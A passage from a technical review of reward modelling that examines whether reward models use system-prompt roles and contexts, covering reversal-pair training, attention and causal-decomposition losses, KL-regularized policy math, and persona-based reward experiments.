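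The UltraFeedback samples had generic contexts such as "Overall quality" or "N/A", which let the model keep its ordinary preferences for requests without a special context. Training made one pass through the data and updated only a small set of added weights.

Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.5% on new RPR criteria and from 74.9% to 96.2% on new scenarios. On Multifaceted Bench, which has no items from RPR, it rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. With the context hidden, accuracy stayed near 50% on all three, so the model could not pick the winners from the responses alone.

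The gain does not depend on a large model. When the researchers repeated the training on a 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma, its accuracy on RPR scenarios rose from 65.5% to 90.9%. The best unmodified model, which has 70 billion parameters, reached 81.1%. Much of the weakness on these scenarios therefore came from training data rather than model capacity. On Multifaceted Bench, though, the small model reached only 68.1%, about the same as Mistral RM before fine-tuning.

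The improvement might have come from the reversals or merely from the presence of contexts in the training data, and a further experiment helps to distinguish these explanations. Preference Collection is the training counterpart of Preference Bench, so its labels seldom depend on the criterion. Multifaceted Collection, the training counterpart of Multifaceted Bench, has several system prompts per request. The table gives accuracy in per cent for versions of Mistral RM. An asterisk means the model was trained on items of the same kind.

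| Added training data | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Preference Collection | 90.8 | 79.8 | 64.1 |
| Preference Collection, Multifaceted Collection, UltraFeedback | 93.1 | 86.1 | 84.7* |
| RPR, UltraFeedback | 98.5* | 96.2* | 78.7 |
| All four | 98.3* | 96.2* | 86.3* |

Training on Preference Collection alone used 40,000 samples, more than the RPR mixture, and every sample had a criterion. Accuracy rose by only 4.9 points on scenarios and fell by 3.8 points on Multifaceted Bench. This fits the explanation based on the loss, that a model learns little from a context unless the label depends on it. Training on the mixture with Multifaceted Collection, where the better answer changes with the system prompt, raised accuracy on scenarios by 11.2 points without any RPR data.

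Reversal training did little harm to performance on ordinary preference data. With no context shown, agreement with Chatbot Arena users fell from 77.6% to 77.2%, and accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.8% to 83.8%.

### Where the fine-tuned model still fails

Pitis and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned model the criterion that asks for bad answers. On Chatbot Arena, agreement with the users' choices fell to 51.8%, compared with 64.8% for the same model before fine-tuning. A full reversal would have lowered agreement to about 23%. The model came closer to a full reversal on Preference Bench, where agreement fell from 91.3% without the criterion to 29.3% with it.

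If reversals were equally likely on all items, the Chatbot Arena figure would mean that the model reversed a little under half of its choices, up from about a quarter before fine-tuning. The context shifted the model's preference, but often not enough to reverse it. RPR may have caused this limit because its responses were evenly matched, so it didn't train the model to choose a generally much worse response when the context favored it. The UltraFeedback samples instead trained the model to choose the generally better response under every context.

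Training pairs for roles should therefore include some in which the response that suits the role, such as a tutor's hint, is clearly weaker by general standards. Reviewers would have to confirm that this response should still be preferred, or the training would only teach the model to give poor answers high scores.

Training on reversed pairs can also do damage. In a second experiment with SHP, Mao and colleagues took half of the original pairs and added a reversed copy of each. Each copy kept the same two responses but swapped their labels, and its prompt ended with an instruction to be as long or as short as possible, whichever favoured the response that had originally lost. This is a context swap in training data, with the length instruction as the context.

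| Training | RewardBench average (%) |
|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 52.0 |
| Original and reversed pairs, ordinary training | 46.4 |
| Original and reversed pairs, prioritized training | 51.6 |

Ordinary training on the mixture made the model worse. Mao and colleagues found that its prompt-free reward came to favour the responses that had originally lost. They explain that the length rule dominated training because it was easier to learn than the preferences in SHP, and that the original preferences and their reversed copies partly cancelled out.

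Prioritized training avoided most of the harm, but its 51.6% average is no better than the average from leaving the reversed pairs out. The researchers say their method gave priority to the original pairs, so it may have avoided the harm by training less on the reversed ones. RewardBench can't show whether the model learned to follow the length instructions, and all three averages are close to chance.

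The difference from RPR probably has several causes. Pitis and colleagues started with a competent reward model, while Mao and colleagues started with a small language model that had not yet learned to score responses. RPR's criteria are also so varied that no single rule explains the labels. A dataset where every reversal comes from switching "tutor" to "reference service" would be closer to the SHP experiment. A model trained on such a dataset could learn one rule about hints and apply it too widely.

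### Remedies that keep the original preference pairs

Writing reversal pairs takes effort, and other researchers have tried to make better use of ordinary data. Dou and colleagues' method, AttnRM, divides each long context into ten parts and has a language model mark the parts that matter for judging the two responses. Training then lowers the usual Bradley-Terry loss while raising the reward model's attention to the marked parts and spreading that attention evenly over their tokens. Without the even spreading, the model tended to put a lot of attention on a few tokens that were useful only in the training data.

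Average accuracy on four unfamiliar preference sets rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. Dou and colleagues give hand-edited examples but not AttnRM's results on the obvious test, the RPR scenario swap that their standard model mostly failed. In one example, the original request is for help with changing one's diet, and the reply is about preparing plant-based meals. The edited request is for ways to reduce environmental impact, which the same reply barely addresses. After the edit, the standard model's score for the reply fell from 3.06 to 2.91, and AttnRM's fell from 2.89 to 1.57. AttnRM's larger drop looks better, but the prompt offset could account for either change because only one reply was scored. Scoring a second reply under both requests would settle whether it does.

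In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good response should reveal what the user asked for. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response alone. Each of 20,000 prompts came with four responses by different writers, so that habits of style would tend to cancel out, leaving the shared subject. The decoder's error, $s$, is small when the response closely reflects the prompt.

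The method then changes the loss for a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the reward scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $k$ sets the strength of the new term. If the chosen response reflects the prompt better, the new term is negative and the reward model needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. For example, with a term of −1, a lead of 2 counts as a lead of 1, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the lead rises from 0.12 to 0.27. If the rejected response reflects the prompt better, the gradient shrinks. Pairs in which the chosen response also reflects the prompt better therefore have more influence on training.

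In tests of the decoder, the original response had a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. With the method, a 9-billion-parameter reward model chose an on-topic rewrite over one that drifted from the subject 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%. But its accuracy on safety tasks fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and a smaller model's fell from 83.2% to 79.1%. Lu and colleagues explain that a correct refusal departs from what the prompt literally asks for, so it can look irrelevant. To limit the problem, they switch the new term off when the chosen response has a much larger error than the rejected one.

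Some roles may create the same difficulty. Suppose a student asks for the number of moles of water, and a tutor should give a hint instead of the answer. The worked answer may reflect the literal request at least as well as the hint does, and either response would show that the question was about moles of water. The method doesn't guarantee that the word "tutor" will affect the decoder's output, particularly if its training prompts rarely assign roles.

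The table sets the four methods side by side. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Method | What it changes | Test | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal pairs, Pitis and colleagues | The training data | RPR scenarios | 74.9 | 96.2 |
| Attention training, Dou and colleagues | The loss | Four unfamiliar preference sets | 58.8 | 60.7 |
| Data prioritization, Mao and colleagues | Which pairs to train on | RewardBench, 8B model | 72 | 82 |
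| Intent reconstruction, Lu and colleagues | The loss | RewardBench, 9B model | 83.2 | 86.8 |

Only RPR tests a context swap. The other gains could come from less length bias or better general judgment, so they don't show whether the reward model would change its preference if given a different role.

The RewardBench gains are also hard to compare. Mao and colleagues' ordinary model reached 72% after training on 300,000 pairs, while Lu and colleagues' reached 83% with 70,000 pairs from the same collection. The base models differ, and a weak baseline is easier to improve on.

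None of these methods can create information that the data lack. If no pair in a dataset depends on whether the assistant is a tutor, more attention to the word "tutor" won't teach the model which reply to prefer. For social roles, reversal pairs look like the better starting point, and the other methods might help a model learn more from them.

### What a pass shows after training on similar items

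The 98.5% on RPR criteria is higher than the 97% agreement human reviewers reached on a sample of the labels. No prompt appears in both the training and test sets, so the model did not memorize the test items. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote both sets in the same way, and a response written to satisfy a criterion may repeat some of its wording. Fine-tuning could teach a reward model to detect this repetition, which would help less with responses from another source.

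Accuracy on a different kind of data gives a better idea of what the model learned. Training on RPR raised accuracy on Multifaceted Bench by 10.8 points, while a model that also trained on Multifaceted data gained 18.4. Training on the mixture with Multifaceted data raised accuracy on RPR scenarios by 11.2 points, compared with 21.3 for training on RPR itself. Each time, a little over half of the available improvement carried over. This suggests that the model learned a fairly general skill and also adapted somewhat to each dataset. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and responses for both datasets, so they may share patterns that human writing lacks.

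For social roles, a tester can hold back whole pairs of roles to test whether training generalises. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on two pairs: tutor and reference service, and patient and doctor. New chemistry questions for the tutor would test whether the model learned the roles it practised. Messages to a friend and a manager, ideally written by someone who didn't write the training examples, would test whether it learned to work out what an unfamiliar relationship calls for. If paired accuracy rises by 30 points on the practised roles and by 3 on the new ones, the model has learned little beyond those it practised.

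A reward model that handles only the roles it was trained on may be enough for some products. If a hospital's assistant only ever addresses patients and doctors, the hospital can reasonably train the reward model on those two audiences. A company that lets thousands of deployers write their own system prompts needs a reward model that also handles roles it wasn't trained on.

Training on reversals also makes invariance items more important. In the RPR data, swapping a context for its partner always reverses the right answer, so a model could learn to change its preference whenever the context changes. The bland contexts in the UltraFeedback samples give some protection against this, but no sample shows the same two responses with the same winner under two different, specific contexts. Developers can add such pairs to the training data, for instance the leaf question with its false answer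 about carotenoids. The test then needs false answers on other subjects, because a model trained on this one may only have learned that the claim about carotenoids is wrong.

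## What happens to a model trained on a reward that ignores the role

Suppose a developer skips the reversal pairs and trains an assistant with a reward model that prefers the same answer for every audience. The assistant still receives the system prompt and may already write differently for children and specialists. Whether it keeps doing so depends on how strongly the reward model prefers that answer and how far training lets the assistant move from its starting point.

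### The best policy under a KL penalty

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the usual objective. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and is zero if they haven't moved. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best policy has a simple form:

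$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To check this, solve the first equation for $r(x,y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

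Dividing the probabilities of two replies removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\; e^{d/\beta}$$

where $d$ is the preference margin. Any prompt offset cancels, as before, so the scores affect the best policy only through these margins.

### One preference, two audiences

Suppose the starting policy writes either a plain or a detailed answer about autumn leaves. The odds are 3 to 1 in favor of the plain answer when the audience is a child, and 3 to 1 in favor of the detailed answer when the audience is a specialist. The reward model scores the detailed answer 2 points higher whoever the audience is. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the plain answer by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135.

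For the child, the odds of the plain answer fall from 3 to 0.41, so its share drops from 75% to about 29%. For the specialist, the odds fall from 0.33 to 0.045, and the share drops from 25% to about 4%. The odds for the child are still nine times the odds for the specialist, so in that sense the policy is as sensitive to the audience as before, but both audiences now mostly get the detailed answer.

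A tester could describe this result as no change, because the odds ratio is still 9, or as a halving, because the gap between the two shares fell from 50 percentage points to 25. Reporting the share for each audience avoids the confusion.

A reward model can fail a swap test and still do much less damage than one that ignores the role. The reward model in the earlier leaf item also ranked the detailed answer higher for both audiences, but by 0.8 points for the children and 2.1 for the biologists. After the same starting policy is trained on these margins, the probability of the plain answer is 57% for the child and 4% for the specialist. The 1.3-point difference between the margins multiplies the odds ratio by $e^{1.3}$, from 9 to about 33. Training therefore makes the policy more sensitive to the audience, even though the reward model's paired accuracy on this item is zero.

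Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores. If detailed answers always score higher than plain ones, it keeps a plain answer only when all N replies are plain. For the child, that happens with probability $0.75^N$. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Plain answer for the child | Plain answer for the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 75% | 25% |
| Training with $\beta = 1$, detailed answer leads by 2 for both | 29% | 4% |
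| Training with $\beta = 1$, detailed answer leads by 0.8 and 2.1 | 57% | 4% |
| Best of 4, either reward model | 32% | 0.4% |
| Best of 16, either reward model | 1% | almost 0% |

A lead of 0.01 would give the same results for best-of-N selection, but would hardly affect training at $\beta = 1$. However, a developer who uses selection can undo the damage by switching to another reward model, while one who has trained the model can restore the old behaviour only if they kept a copy of the original.

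Published values of $\beta$ are often much smaller than 1. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05 when they trained policies with reward models from their cultural benchmark. At that value, a lead of 0.1 would shift the odds as much as a lead of 2 does in the example. Training usually stops well before the optimum, and some methods rescale the rewards, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

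### Policies trained with and without the user's persona

No published experiment seems to have trained two policies that differ only in whether the reward model uses a social role. The closest comparison, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), concerns user personas. Each persona is a language model's summary of what one user likes, based on that user's earlier conversations.

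The experiment started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For each request, the persona-based method generated 64 replies, scored them with a reward model that had the persona in its input, and trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest. A second policy was trained on the same requests with scores that ignored the persona.

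They evaluated the policies on later conversations from 100 users. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, compared each reply with ChatGPT's original one. The table gives win rates in per cent, and its last row is for a policy that learned from users' complaints instead of reward scores.

| Policy | Personal fit, persona hidden from the policy | Personal fit, persona shown | Instruction following, persona hidden |
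|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2 | 39.8 | 30.6 |
| Generic rewards | 52.7 | 54.2 | 43.3 |
| Persona-based rewards | 61.0 | 62.3 | 46.8 |
| Rewrites guided by users' complaints | 54.6 | 62.5 | 45.5 |

Generic rewards improved personal fit by 14.5 points, and persona-based rewards improved it by 8.3 points more than that. So a reward that ignores the user can still help when most users want similar things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred a serious tone and 77.1% wanted clearly structured answers.

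In the second column, showing the persona to the persona-based policy added only 1.3 points, about the same as for the untrained model, so it is unclear what the policy learned. It may infer each user's tastes from the conversation in progress, or it may have become better at writing what WildChat users like in general.

Length could explain part of that. On AlpacaEval 2, a general test of instruction following, its win rate was 10 points higher than the generic policy's, but less than 1 point higher after a correction for length. It therefore probably writes longer answers, and more of the sampled users wanted expansive answers than concise ones.

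By contrast, showing the persona added 7.9 points for the policy trained on rewrites. In that method, the model revises a reply after the user complains about it, and training favours the revision with the persona in the prompt. This policy seems to have learned to use a persona, which is closer to what a deployer wants from a system prompt.

Some of the 8.3 points may come from the candidate replies rather than the scoring, because the persona-based method also shows the persona to the policy when it writes the 64 replies. Jin and colleagues also ran a human study, but it compared their trained policies with the untrained model, not with the generic-reward policy.

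### Selection with a reward model trained on system prompts

In 2024, Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Janus-RM, on pairs of replies to the same request. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning reply for the stated system prompt and the losing reply for a different one. This is close to the reversal training described earlier, so Janus-RM probably uses its context.

They then had two versions of their language model, Janus, write 64 replies to each item in Multifaceted Bench, and Janus-RM picked one. The average rating given by GPT-4 Turbo rose from 4.14 to 4.28 out of 5 for one version and from 4.24 to 4.31 for the other. For the first version, most of the gain came from two of the five groups of requests, and a third group didn't improve.

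The researchers did not compare Janus-RM with a reward model that ignores the system prompt, so Janus-RM may simply have picked better-written replies, which would also score higher on the benchmark. When they removed the system prompts and had Janus answer the requests alone, its ratings fell only slightly, even though the rating criteria still reflected the missing prompts. Having Janus-RM select from the same 64 replies without seeing the system prompt would have shown whether it was using the prompt or just picking better writing.

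### Whether a reward model's test score predicts the policy

Zang and colleagues report the strongest link between a reward model's sensitivity and its policy's behaviour, but they studied sensitivity to typos, stray usernames and changes of style, which should not affect the reward. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models from their audit of reactions to these disturbances, and trained two policies with each, one on clean data and one on disturbed data. GPT-5 judged which policy gave better answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the policy trained on disturbed data won (rank correlation −0.881).

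Choosing five models from each end of the range makes a strong correlation likely. If every low-risk model beat every high-risk one and the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average about −0.76. The result is good evidence that oversensitivity to wording harms the policy, but it doesn't show that a reward model's failure to use a role harms the policy in the same way.

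The cultural evidence comes from more models. Zhang and colleagues trained policies from one starting point with 17 reward models and tested them on three cultural benchmarks. The reward models' accuracy on the team's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10%. The contrast was similar when 20 reward models each chose among 16 replies. So a cultural test predicts cultural behaviour much better than a general one. But a reward model can score well on the cultural test by knowing a lot about each culture, and nobody checked whether the policies changed their answers when only the country changed.

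Personal fit was much harder to predict. Ma and colleagues tested six reward models, none of which received the user's profile, by training a half-billion-parameter policy with each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and personal fit was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 after training. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 with only six models, although Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor. The least accurate reward model, which was right on 49% to 59% of pairs depending on the subject, produced the second-best policy.

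In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the starting policy's average score for meeting users' criteria was 0.14. Best-of-16 selection raised it to between 0.18 and 0.23 with all six reward models. Training produced averages from 0.08 to 0.33, and two policies ended up below the starting average. The KL penalty was set to zero, so the policies were not penalized for moving away from their starting point. All six reward models lacked the profile, so the differences must come from their general preferences and from how well training went.

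A mismatch between the reward model and the policy can also confound the comparison. Malik and colleagues found that even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve a policy when the two were built from different starting models. A developer who replaces a role-blind reward model with one that passes swap tests could therefore get a worse assistant for reasons unrelated to roles.

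### When the starting policy keeps its role behaviour

More optimistically, the formula also implies that a strong enough tendency in the starting policy survives training, because a reward that ignores the role shifts the odds by the same factor for every audience. If the starting policy gives children the plain answer 99 times in 100, the same 2-point reward advantage for the detailed answer lowers the plain answer's share only to 93%.

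Instruction training, in which a model learns from example replies without a reward model, can build such a habit. Lee and colleagues trained one version of Janus on generally helpful replies with a default system prompt, and another on varied system prompts with matching replies. The first averaged 3.87 on Multifaceted Bench and the second 4.17. The difference is about twice the larger gain from picking among 64 replies with Janus-RM, although the same doubt about the benchmark applies.

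Jin and colleagues' generic-reward policy offers a little direct support. Showing it the persona improved personal fit by 1.5 points after training, compared with 1.6 before, so generic rewards did not noticeably reduce its use of the persona. But the effect was already small before training, which left little room for it to shrink. Starting with a policy that responds strongly to roles would be a much better test.

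The starting policy also limits what training with a good reward model can achieve. If a chemistry assistant never writes hints, a reward model that scores hints from tutors higher has none to reinforce, and the formula keeps their probability at zero. The developer first has to add examples of good replies for that role.

The formula may be too optimistic because it treats every prompt separately. A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so training it to give detailed answers to specialists could change how it writes for children in ways that the reward on children's prompts does not explain.

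The missing experiment could use existing methods and two reward models from Pitis and colleagues' work, Mistral RM before and after training on reversals. A researcher could train one copy of a policy with each, using the same prompts and the same $\beta$, then count how often each copy gives a hint as a tutor and as a reference service. If the formula holds, a reward model with no margin change should leave the odds ratio between the two roles unchanged, while a margin change of $m$ should multiply it by $e^{m/\beta}$. A fall in the odds ratio under the role-blind reward would mean that training had weakened the policy's use of the role.
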